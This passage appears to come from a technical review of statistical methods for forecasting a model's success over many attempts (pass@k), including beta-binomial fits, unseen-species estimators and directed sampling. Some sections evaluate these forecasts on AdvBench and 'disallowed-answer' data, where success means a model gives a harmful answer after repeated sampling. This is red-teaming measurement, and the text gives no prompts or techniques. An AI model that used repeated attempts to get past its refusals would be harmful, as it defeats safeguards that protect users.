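The probability of exactly c successes in n attempts is C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. The expected fraction of tasks with each count therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², …, p^n, which are the first n moments of the distribution of p. Two distributions that share these moments produce the same expected fractions, however many tasks there are.

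A task's pass@k is also a polynomial of degree k in p; for example, pass@3 = 3p − 3p² + p³. If k is at most n, the average pass@k involves only moments that the counts determine, so the estimator of Chen and colleagues needs no assumption about how p varies between tasks. For larger k, the average also involves higher moments, which have to come from an assumed shape for the distribution of p.

An example with two attempts per task illustrates the limit. On benchmark A, a quarter of the tasks are impossible and the rest have p = 0.2. On benchmark B, three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0.3.

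| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no success in two attempts | 73% | 73% |
| Tasks with one success | 24% | 24% |
| Tasks with two successes | 3% | 3% |
| Average pass@2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average pass@10 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Average pass@20 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.75 | ≈ 1 |

Two attempts per task are not enough to distinguish A from B, even with a million tasks. A third attempt per task makes this possible in principle because the third moments differ, but pass@3 differs by only 0.0015, so detecting the difference would take a very large number of tasks.

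In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove that with n attempts per task, every method has an expected error above 1/(4n) for some distribution of the success rate p, even with unlimited tasks. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average gap between the true and estimated success rates when both are sorted. The proof uses pairs of distributions that have the same first n moments but are at least 1/(2n) apart. They also give a method that achieves an error of order 1/n by estimating the moments and finding a distribution that fits them, but their guarantee requires the number of tasks to grow exponentially with n.

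A few moments are sometimes enough to determine a distribution almost completely. Tian and colleagues used records of about 8,000 dog litters to ask whether the chance p of a male puppy varies between litters. They estimated the average of p at 0.497 and the average of p² at 0.249. With that mean, the average of p² can't be below 0.247, so p can vary only slightly, and the data are compatible with p = 1/2 for every litter. Benchmark success rates vary widely between tasks, so a few moments leave many more distributions possible.

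*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to F. M. Lord, who studied psychological tests in the 1960s. Lord wanted to know how ability varies across a population when each person has answered only a few questions. Here, each person corresponds to a task and each question to an attempt.

Vinayak and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood without assuming a shape for the distribution of p. The method chooses, from all possible distributions, one that makes the observed counts most probable. They prove that its error is of order 1/n when n is at most of order log N, where N is the number of tasks, and of order 1/√(n·log N) for larger n, up to roughly N^(2/9). No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. Vinayak and colleagues also note that many different distributions can fit the counts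 equally well.

These guarantees barely constrain the left tail, because changes there have little effect on the earth mover's distance. Moving a tenth of all tasks from p = 0.001 to p = 0 changes the distance by only 0.0001 but lowers the average pass@10,000 by 0.1. In general, an error of d in the distance allows an error of up to k·d in the average pass@k. If d is about 1/n, this bound is useless once k reaches n.

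### Unseen species and unsolved tasks

Ecologists have a closely related problem. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts this history and gives the estimate that Good and Toulmin published in 1956, which is 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

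The same sum applies to unsolved tasks, with successes in place of sightings. If p is small, the number of successes in n attempts has mean λ = np, and the chance of exactly i successes is close to λ^i·e^(−λ)/i!. The chance that the model fails n attempts and then succeeds at least once in the next r·n is e^(−λ)·(1 − e^(−rλ)). Expanding the second factor and adding up over tasks gives

newly solved tasks ≈ r·Φ₁ − r²·Φ₂ + r³·Φ₃ − …,

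where Φᵢ is the number of tasks with exactly i successes so far. No assumption about the distribution of p enters.

For 128 tasks from the worked example, the expected numbers of tasks with one, two and three successes in 100 attempts are 8.7, 5.6 and 4.3. With r = 1, the whole sum is about 5.4, which is the average number of additional tasks that another 100 attempts at each task would solve. But in a single experiment the forecast has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 10 tasks, because each of the roughly 99 solved tasks adds one to the sum if its number of successes is odd and subtracts one if it is even. With 10,000 tasks, the forecast would be about 420, with a standard error of about 90.

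Forecasts beyond a doubling are harder because the weights r^i grow exponentially with the number of successes i. At r = 9, a task with ten successes would get a weight of about 3.5 billion. Orlitsky and colleagues control the sum by shrinking the later terms. They prove that forecasts can then succeed for any distribution as long as r is at most proportional to the logarithm of the sample size. This guarantee covers a model like repeated sampling, in which each species has its own chance of turning up in each sample. For two related models, they also prove that no method can extend this range by more than a constant factor. Because of the logarithm, a sample of 10,000 allows a ratio r only twice as large as a sample of 100.

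Forecasts become less accurate well before that horizon. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2019) shows that the best achievable error shrinks more slowly with sample size once r exceeds 1. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives a form of this result in which, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the typical error takes 2^(r+1) times as much data. That is four times as much for a forecast of the next doubling (r = 1) and about a thousand times as much for a forecast up to ten times the original number of attempts (r = 9).

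For still longer forecasts, Eriksson, like earlier researchers, assumes a power law. Its exponent can then be estimated by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number seen at all. Unlike the number of unseen species, the number of unsolved tasks in a benchmark is known, so the corresponding ratio for a benchmark is the number of tasks solved exactly once divided by the number unsolved. The expected share of tasks with exactly one success in n attempts is n times the drop in the failure share at the n-th attempt. The ratio therefore estimates the steepness of the failure curve at n, which equals b if the power law holds there.

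In the worked example with 128 tasks and 10,000 attempts each, the ratio would be calculated from only about two tasks solved once and seven unsolved. The ratio describes the curve at 10,000 attempts, and extending it to more attempts depends on the assumed power law.

### More tasks or more attempts?

With a fixed budget, more attempts per task means fewer tasks. The table shows four ways to divide 100,000 attempts among tasks drawn from the worked example. For each design, it gives the failure share at the largest k that the design can estimate without assuming a shape.

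| Tasks × attempts per task | Largest k | Failure share at that k | Standard error | Tasks still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.005 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 × 100 | 100 | 0.225 | 0.013 | 225 |
| 100 × 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 10 × 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

Running a few attempts on each of many tasks gives a precise estimate of the early part of the curve but doesn't directly measure the rest. Measuring the far end takes many attempts per task, and if only a few tasks are used, the error there can be larger than the quantity being estimated.

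For a fixed k, once each task has k attempts, adding tasks usually reduces the standard error of the failure share more than adding attempts does. With 128 tasks, k = 100 and 100 attempts per task, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 2.6 points, while unlimited attempts at the original 128 would lower it only to 3.2 points, because the remaining error comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

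This calculation treats the tasks as a sample from a wider population. If only those 128 tasks matter, the error with 100 attempts is 1.8 points, and unlimited attempts would remove it. Two papers could therefore correctly report quite different error bars for the same data.

### Sampling until the first success

Researchers can stop attempting a task as soon as the model solves it, instead of making the same number of attempts at every task. Let T be the number of attempts needed to solve a task, and let p be the task's success rate per attempt. The probability that T exceeds k is (1 − p)^k, so the fraction of tasks with T above k directly estimates the failure share at k.

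Some tasks would take an impractical number of attempts to solve, so the design needs a cap. In the worked example, a cap of 10,000 attempts per task brings the average to about 810, as calculated earlier. These attempts are enough to estimate the failure share at every k up to 10,000, and hence the same 10,000 moments that 10,000 attempts at every task would give. The estimates are somewhat less precise because each task contributes one waiting time instead of a long record. With 128 sampled tasks, the standard error of the failure share at k = 100 is 3.7 points rather than 3.2.

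The design also suits hard tasks because its relative precision barely depends on p. A first success at attempt T gives a 95% interval for p from about 0.025/T to 3.7/T, whether T is 50 or 5,000. With a fixed n, the relative error grows as p falls, and tasks with p far below 1/n mostly give no successes. Researchers can narrow the interval by waiting for more successes. Ten successes give a relative error of roughly 30% but take about ten times as many attempts as one. Tasks that reach the cap without a success still give only an upper limit on p, equal to 3 divided by the cap.

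Stopping early affects some calculations but not the fitted distribution. If the first success comes at attempt n, the likelihood (the probability of the data, viewed as a function of p) is p·(1 − p)^(n−1). One success in a planned n attempts has likelihood n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). The extra factor n doesn't involve p, so both likelihoods peak at the same p and give the same fitted distribution. Kazdan and colleagues rely on this when they direct attempts towards the hardest tasks, because a rule based only on past outcomes leaves the best-fitting parameters unchanged. The argument fails if researchers leave out the unsolved tasks or use information outside the record to decide when to stop.

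Stopping at the first success biases averages of observed rates upward. If the success comes on attempt T, the observed rate is 1/T, and its expected value is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true success rate. This is 4.7 times too high for p = 0.01 and 6.9 times too high for p = 0.001. The standard estimator of pass@k is also biased upward when applied to attempts that stopped at a success. The stopping rule changes exact intervals too. With a single success at attempt n, the upper end is about 3.7/n if the success ended the sampling and 5.6/n if n was fixed in advance.

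### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Researchers usually judge the tail by plotting the average curve on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn against this because many distributions that are not power laws also look roughly straight over a limited range, and a high R² (the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for) does little to exclude them. They recommend fitting the exponent by maximum likelihood, checking with simulated data whether the fit is plausible, and then comparing its likelihood with that of alternatives such as the log-normal. When they applied these tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought followed power laws, some passed and others failed.

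The earlier distribution, with equal numbers of tasks in every power of ten of success rate from one in a million to 1, has no power-law tail, but its curve can look like a straight line on logarithmic axes. The last column gives values from a straight line fitted on those axes to the four points from 10 to 10,000 attempts and then extended.

| Attempts (k) | True failure share | Fitted power law |
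|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

The line has an R² of 0.98 and an exponent of 0.14. Over the fitted range, it is off by at most about 4 points, which is close to the standard error at each data point from sampling 128 tasks. But at a million attempts, it is off by a factor of ten.

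A plotted curve can also look more convincing than it is because its points all come from the same attempts. For a task with some successes and some failures, Kazdan and colleagues show that the estimate of pass@k at one value of k determines the estimates at all the others. A smooth curve with hundreds of points therefore contains no more information than the number of successes on each task.

Likelihood comparisons avoid that problem by using the success counts directly. They can reject a power law that has the wrong shape at success rates around 1/n or higher. Tasks with much lower rates nearly all have zero successes. Schaeffer and colleagues note that researchers still know roughly how many tasks lie below 1/n, though not their individual rates. But a power law, a log-normal and a group of impossible tasks can all put the same number of tasks there, and no test on the success counts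 can distinguish them.

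## How accurately can success at many attempts be forecast from few?

Forecasts for more attempts than were made on each task can fail because the assumed distribution of success rates has the wrong shape or because the data are noisy. Of the four published methods, one extends the average curve, two fit a distribution to the results of individual tasks, and one uses only the number of tasks still unsolved after each round of attempts.

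### Extending the average curve

The most common method assumes that the benchmark average follows −log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b). Taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

log(−log(pass@k)) ≈ log a − b·log k.

Researchers estimate the average pass@k for every k from 1 to n, the number of attempts per task. They then fit the line, whose slope is −b, by least squares and extend it to larger k.

Kazdan and colleagues object that least squares treats the points as independent and equally reliable. In fact, all the points come from the same attempts, and their errors differ greatly. For a task with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard error of the estimate is 0.01 at k = 1 but 0.48 at k = 100. A weighted fit would require these errors for every k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance of the standard estimator for a task with a given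 success rate, which could help supply the weights.

Their objection about shape, that a slowly falling term may become dominant only beyond the range of the data, is harder to address. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.7 and 0.2, a straight line through the failure shares at 1 and 100 attempts predicts a failure share of 0.003 at 10,000 attempts, but the true value is 0.009. Adding tasks would reduce the random error in the prediction but would not remove this bias.

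The regression can do well when its assumed shape is roughly right. The table uses the exact averages from the worked example with b = 0.3 and extends a line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts. The last column uses the regression formula that Kazdan and colleagues print, which is missing a logarithm.

| Attempts (k) | True pass@k | Standard regression | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
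| 10 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 1,000 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.943 | 0.952 | 1.49 |

The printed formula makes −log(pass@k) itself linear in log k, so pass@k grows as a power of k and eventually exceeds 1. The standard form keeps pass@k below 1 because a·k^(−b) is always positive.

Kazdan and colleagues may have used the printed formula in their tests, not just mistyped it in the paper. They report that the regression often predicted pass rates above 1, which they capped at 1 before computing errors. The standard regression cannot produce such predictions. If they did use the printed formula, their tests are weak evidence of how well the standard regression forecasts.

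### Fitting a distribution to the observed success rates

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of p instead of the average curve. They compute each task's observed success rate, c/n, where c is the number of successes in n attempts. They then sort these rates into bins, with all rates below 1/n in a single bin that holds the tasks with no successes. Next, they choose a family of distributions, such as a beta distribution rescaled to a maximum below 1, and find the parameters that make the observed bin counts most probable. The fitted distribution gives the tail exponent directly, and averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over it gives a forecast of pass@k.

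This method and the regression agreed less closely on the disallowed-answer data than on the Pythia data. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this is because attempts in the disallowed-answer data stopped at the first success, which the fit did not account for.

They tested efficiency on synthetic data with a known exponent b. They repeatedly discarded some of the tasks and attempts, applied both methods to the rest, and measured the relative error, |estimated b − true b|/b. The distributional method had about a tenth of the regression's error. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

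A tenfold difference in this error can change a forecast substantially. If b is 0.3 and the failure share at 100 attempts is known exactly, a 50% error in b changes the forecast failure share at 10,000 attempts by a factor of two, while a 5% error changes it by about 7%. But the synthetic data followed a power law by construction, so the test shows how efficiently the method estimates an exponent when there is one, not how well it forecasts a real benchmark whose tail may have another shape.

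Kazdan and colleagues reply that the binning puts too much weight on the left tail. They drew 10,000 success rates from a uniform distribution, simulated 100 attempts at each task, and fitted a density to the counts in the bins. The density was visibly too high near zero. Too heavy a left tail makes forecasts too low, and they found the same error on real data. They attribute the excess weight to bins that are wider at low success rates, although logarithmically spaced bins normally get narrower towards zero.

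Another weakness is that the method treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate. A task with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, which would put it in the lowest bin. In the worked example, 25.1% of tasks have p below 0.01, but only 22.5% have no successes in 100 attempts. Fitting only the lowest bin, with β = 1, would give b = 0.32 instead of 0.30. This error makes the left tail too light in this example, so the direction of the bias can depend on the distribution.

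The two groups also disagree about the third parameter, the maximum success rate, which Schaeffer and colleagues considered essential. Schaeffer and colleagues set it slightly above the highest observed rate. Kazdan and colleagues trace this rule to uniform distributions and consider it unjustified for a beta distribution. They derived a proper likelihood for the three-parameter version but found that the extra parameter did not improve forecasts, probably because an ordinary beta distribution can approximate one with a low maximum. When β is large, its density at success rate p contains a factor close to e^(−βp), so few tasks have success rates far above 1/β.

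### Fitting the success counts

The method of Kazdan and colleagues, which takes its inspiration from Levi's model, avoids both the bins and the observed rates. It assumes that each task's p comes from a beta distribution and that its successes follow from independent attempts. The first parameter of the beta distribution is the tail exponent, so it is written b here. The probability of c successes in n attempts is the binomial probability averaged over the beta distribution:

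P(c) = C(n, c) · B(b + c, β + n − c) / B(b, β),

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the b and β that maximise it. Tasks with no successes need no special treatment, and n can differ from task to task.

The forecast of the failure share after k attempts is then B(b, β + k)/B(b, β), which equals the product

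β/(b + β) × (β + 1)/(b + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(b + β + k − 1).

The first factor is the chance that the first attempt at a randomly chosen task fails. Each later factor is the chance that the next attempt also fails, given that all earlier ones did.

With two attempts per task, the fit is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose 73% of the tasks have no successes, 24% have one and 3% have two, as on benchmarks A and B in the previous section. The average of p is then 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, and the average of p² is 0.03. A beta distribution can match both averages exactly, and this maximises the likelihood because it reproduces all three proportions. The parameters satisfy

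b + β = (0.15 − 0.03)/(0.03 − 0.15²) = 16,

so b = 0.15 × 16 = 2.4 and β = 13.6. The forecast failure share after two attempts is 13.6/16 × 14.6/17 = 0.73, as observed. Continuing the product gives the forecasts in the table. The second column shows what happens if all the tasks have the average success rate.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k if every p were 0.15 | Beta-binomial forecast | True value, benchmark A | True value, benchmark B |
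|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 100 | ≈ 1 | 0.993 | 0.75 | ≈ 1 |

For B, where every task is solvable, the beta-binomial forecast is within three points of the truth throughout. For A, where a quarter of the tasks are impossible, it is 24 points too high at 100 attempts. Both cases have the same counts and therefore the same forecast, so the forecaster could not detect the error from the fit.

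Even so, it is better than using the average success rate, which gives a higher estimate at every k. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same point. It predicts success over repeated attempts by fitting beta-binomial models to ten sampled answers per question, at answer-length limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens.

### Which task should get the next attempt?

Kazdan and colleagues also change how the attempts are divided between tasks. Their procedure starts with no attempts at any task and repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

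1. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, keep the tasks with the fewest attempts.
3. Pick one of these at random, make one attempt at it and record the result.

They then fit the beta-binomial model to all the counts.

At first every task has zero successes, so each gets one attempt. A task that succeeds then gets no more attempts until all the others have succeeded too. Up to that point, the procedure is the same as the cycling policy in *More Bang for the Buck*. If a benchmark contains even one impossible task, the procedure never tries for second successes.

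To justify concentrating on hard tasks, Kazdan and colleagues analyse a simpler estimator, which puts the observed rate c/n into (1 − p)^k. The variance of c/n is p(1 − p)/n. A small change in the rate changes (1 − p)^k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, so the variance of the estimated failure probability is approximately

k²·p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n.

For a fixed total number of attempts, the sum of these variances is smallest when each task's n is proportional to the square root of the part of its variance that does not involve n. This gives the allocation quoted earlier, √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

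To find its peak, take the logarithm of the expression under the root, log p + (2k − 1)·log(1 − p), and set its derivative to zero. Then 1/p = (2k − 1)/(1 − p), which gives p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, the peak is at p = 0.0005:

| Success rate (p) | Attempts relative to a task at the peak, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.23 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 |
| 0.0005 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 |

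Tasks with p = 0.01 should get almost no attempts. Below the peak, the ideal number of attempts falls much more gradually as p decreases, reaching zero only for an impossible task. The directed procedure does not follow this decline because it cannot distinguish a task with p = 0.00001 from an impossible one, but it does avoid wasting attempts on easy tasks. On one of the real data sets, Kazdan and colleagues found that it came much closer to the ideal allocation than equal sampling did.

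However, the derivation supports the procedure only loosely. It requires the error in c/n to be small compared with 1/k, which for a task at the peak takes many more than k/2 attempts and so leaves little to forecast. The result also concerns a different estimator from the beta-binomial fit, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that directed sampling reduces the variance of their own method.

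Their synthetic tests separate the effect of the fit from that of the sampling. In one test, they drew 64 success rates from a uniform distribution and forecast pass@1,000 from 256 attempts, an average of four per task. They report mean squared errors, and the typical errors below are the square roots of those values.

| Fit | Equal sampling | Directed sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
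| Binned distribution | 17 points | 5 points |

Changing the fit improves the forecast far more than changing the sampling. This is an easy test for the beta-binomial model because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, so the model assumes exactly the right shape.

Directed sampling helped most when a few tasks were much harder than the rest, for example when one task had p = 0.0001 and the others had p between 0.1 and 0.3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's results on GSM8K have a similar pattern, with a single very hard problem. Directed sampling also helped when half of the tasks had p = 0.3 and the other half were impossible. Equal sampling then gave forecasts that were too high, because it made too few attempts at the unsolved tasks to show that they were impossible rather than just hard. If most tasks are hard, the two ways of sampling are nearly the same,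 since few tasks are solved early enough to free attempts for others.

### Tests on real data

For their main test, Kazdan and colleagues used recorded attempts at programming problems from CodeContests, mathematics problems from MATH, and harmful requests from AdvBench, where success means the model gives a disallowed answer. Each data set had 100 to 200 problems and results for three to six models. They forecast pass@k from a small random subset of the attempts and compared the forecasts with pass@k computed from 10,000 attempts per problem, for k between 10 and 1,000.

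Their method came closest to this ground truth across the models and data sets. The binned fit consistently underestimated success at large k, and the regression often did worse. For some models, their method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of its competitors', so its typical error was less than a third as large.

The forecasts that Kazdan and colleagues plot for comparison used a total budget of 10,000 attempts. Divided equally among 128 problems, that is about 78 attempts each, so a forecast of pass@1,000 reaches about 13 times as far as equal sampling could measure directly. This is useful, but the gap between a laboratory test and the number of requests a widely used model receives is much larger. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the most advanced models need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher. They add that these developers can also draw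 far more samples, and that fitting power laws might then work better than it did in their tests.

The beta-binomial method differed from its competitors in both its fit and its sampling. It used directed sampling, while the others used equal numbers of attempts per problem. Kazdan and colleagues say they found it difficult to isolate the benefit of directed sampling on their real data. Together with the synthetic results, this suggests that most of the improvement comes from the fit.

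The ground truth for the harmful requests is also in some doubt. Kazdan and colleagues report 10,000 attempts at each of 128 prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues, citing the same original study, describe 159 prompts from a different collection, with attempts that stopped at the first success or after 10,000 failures. If both groups used the same records, most of the reference values for individual prompts are based on a single success. The mathematics and programming data do not have this problem, because Brown and colleagues made all 10,000 attempts regardless of success.

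Even unlimited attempts would not guarantee a correct forecast from a fitted beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of tasks with every p strictly between 0 and 1, their fitted parameters converge as the number of attempts grows. But they converge to the parameters of the best-fitting beta distribution, whose pass@k may differ from the benchmark's. The estimator of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem for k up to n.

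### Counting the unsolved tasks after each round

*More Bang for the Buck* estimates the tail exponent from a run that cycles through the unsolved tasks. Let Rₙ be the number of tasks still unsolved after n rounds. If success rates initially follow a beta distribution with parameters b and β, those of the tasks left after n failures follow a beta distribution with parameters b and β + n. The mean of that distribution is b/(b + β + n), which is the fraction of the remaining tasks that the next round should solve. Therefore, on average,

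Rₙ / (Rₙ − Rₙ₊₁) = (b + β + n)/b = n/b + (b + β)/b.

Plotting the left side against n gives a straight line with slope 1/b. If the initial distribution behaves like a power of p near zero but isn't a beta distribution, the plot becomes straight only after the first few rounds.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The slope gave b = 0.34 ± 0.01, and the failure curve at large k also gave 0.34. The two estimates agree closely, but both come from the same record of up to 100 attempts per problem, and the test covers only one model. The researchers show no such estimates for the two larger models because those models solved almost every problem within a few rounds. They also don't say whether their exponent for SWE-bench Lite came from the straight-line method.

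An estimate from a single run of many rounds would be much noisier. The researchers averaged the number of unsolved problems over random replays of their record, and still stopped the fit at round 15 because later ratios were too noisy. With b = 0.34 and the model's first-round score of 63.7%, the beta model implies that about 23 of the 164 problems remain unsolved after 15 rounds, and that one more round solves about half a problem on average. Many rounds in a single run would therefore solve nothing, and calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

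The same run can supply the counts for a beta-binomial fit. A problem solved in round 7, for example, counts as one success in seven attempts. The fit can use every round because its likelihood has no small denominators. The plot is still a useful check, because clear curvature after the early rounds would suggest that the beta distribution has the wrong shape.

### A forecast for a newer model

Kazdan and colleagues' tests use attempts recorded in studies published in 2024. Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath allow a rough check with a later model. The published curve gives only the number of problems solved within k attempts, while a full likelihood would need the number of successes on each problem. One can still choose b and β so that the beta-binomial curve passes through two observed points, then compare the rest of the curve with the data.

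| Attempts (k) | Observed share solved | Curve through k = 1 and 2 | Curve through k = 1 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 34.8% | 34.8% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 39.3% | 39.7% | 38.5% |
| 8 | 42.4% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| 16 | 44.8% | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| 32 | 46.2% | 51.9% | 49.3% |

The first curve, with b = 0.11, predicts about 151 solved problems after 32 attempts, whereas GPT-5 solved 134. The second, with b = 0.09, predicts 143, and it overshoots less partly because it extrapolates over only a fourfold increase in attempts.

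The first forecast is also very sensitive to chance because it depends on how many additional problems the second attempt solved. If that number had been 12 instead of 16, the forecast for 32 attempts would have been 46%, almost exactly the observed value, so the error may be partly noise. The observed curve also flattens faster than the second fit predicts, as it would if some of the benchmark's faulty problems were impossible to solve.

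One remedy is to include impossible tasks in the model. If a fraction s of tasks has p = 0, the forecast failure share becomes s plus (1 − s) times the beta-binomial value. Levi's ceiling on pass@k has the same effect. Kazdan and colleagues also tried such a model, but they only plot its results and do not discuss whether it improved the forecasts. On benchmark A, two attempts per task were too few to estimate s in addition to b and β, because the ordinary beta distribution already fits the counts perfectly.

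*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a more flexible shape, a weighted mixture of several beta distributions. Each component has its own tail exponent, so at large k the failure share of a two-component mixture is a sum of two power laws, the case where a straight-line fit fails. A two-component mixture has five parameters, two for each beta distribution and one for their relative weight. The counts from n attempts per task provide only n independent proportions, so determining all five parameters requires at least five attempts per task, and in practice a precise estimate would take more.

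The paper also computes 95% intervals for its estimates from the sampling errors in the fitted parameters. These intervals assume that the fitted family is correct. Fitting a single beta distribution to two attempts at each of a million tasks from benchmark A, for example, would give a similar interval for pass@100 that is very narrow and centred on 0.993, while the true value is 0.75.

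## Do low-success tasks also distort comparisons between models and trends over training compute?

So far we have held the model fixed and increased the number of attempts. Researchers also compare different models on the same tasks and track model families as training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) increases. In these comparisons, the effect of low-success tasks depends on the kind of average used.

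### Which tasks an average counts

Suppose that 99 tasks have p = 0.5 and one has p = 0.000001. The table shows how three averages change when p rises only on the hard task and when it rises only on the other 99.

| Change | Mean of p | Mean of log p | Average pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | −0.824 | 0.9900 |
| The hard task rises to 0.001 | 0.495 | −0.755 | 0.9963 |
| The other 99 tasks rise to 0.536 | 0.531 | −0.755 | 0.9900 |

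Multiplying the hard task's success rate by 1,000 barely changes the mean success rate. It changes the mean of log p as much as raising the success rate on each of the other 99 tasks to about 0.54 does, but only the change to the hard task affects average pass@1,000.

If one task's success rate p rises by a small amount d, the mean success rate over N tasks rises by d/N, regardless of p. The mean of log p rises by d/(pN), so doubling any task's success rate raises it by the same amount, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from 0.4 to 0.8. Average pass@k rises by k(1 − p)^(k−1)·d/N, which is negligible for tasks with p far above 1/k.

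The mean of p measures how often a single attempt will work. The mean of log p shows progress on tasks that a model still nearly always fails, which makes it attractive for forecasting, but a single task with p = 0 makes it minus infinity. Papers on repeated sampling mostly take the average first and then the logarithm. With one attempt per task, this gives the logarithm of the mean of p, which hides progress on those tasks just as the mean does.

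### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast based on the mean of log p. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval from models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

−(mean of log p) ≈ a·C^(−c),

where C is training compute and a and c are positive constants.

OpenAI fitted its prediction only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts, because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI's report shows a very accurate forecast of GPT-4's performance on the third-easiest group. Four of the other five forecasts were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest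 group.

The restriction can bias the fitted trend. Suppose the smallest model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem it has a 0.0001 probability of solving on each attempt. It has a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and the problem enters the fit only if that happens. Its observed success rate is then at least 0.001, ten times the true value. This makes small models look better than they are, so the fit underestimates both the rate of improvement from small models to large ones and the next model's performance. More attempts reduce the bias, but OpenAI did not publish the number it used.

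Leaving out the hardest problems also limits what the forecast covers. OpenAI only hypothesised that its formula holds for every problem in HumanEval. The 15 problems outside the six groups are 9% of the benchmark, so they can change the mean of p by at most 9 percentage points, but at large k they could account for nearly all the remaining failures.

### Measuring success rates of one in 100,000

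Researchers can keep more of the hard tasks by sampling many more answers per task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers to each question until one or two had passed, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing passes by attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with model size.

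They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and general text. They then forecast the largest model's success rate from the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using the formula

p = exp(−c·M^(−a)),

where M is the number of parameters. The reasoning is that the probability of writing an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If minus the logarithm of each of these probabilities falls as the same power of M, so does their sum, which is −log p. This assumes that one way of writing the correct answer dominates and that a large enough model would write it with near certainty.

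Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to the average success rate. They also fitted it to each question separately and averaged the resulting forecasts. The separate fits can account for easy questions being close to p = 1 while hard ones are still near zero. The percentages in brackets are relative errors.

| Test | Measured, 2.4 billion parameters | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
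|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% (+9%) | 5.99% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% (+21%) | 4.40% (+3%) |
| Reasoning about dates, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9%) | 0.352% (+2%) |
| Naming films from emoji, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% (−9%) | 0.311% (+19%) |

The abstract highlights the error of 0.05%, which must be partly luck, because with only one or two passes per problem the measured score probably has a sampling error of several percent. The separate fits were much better on three of the four tests and worse on the fourth. All four tests are also short extrapolations. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much compute, because the number of training tokens grew in proportion.

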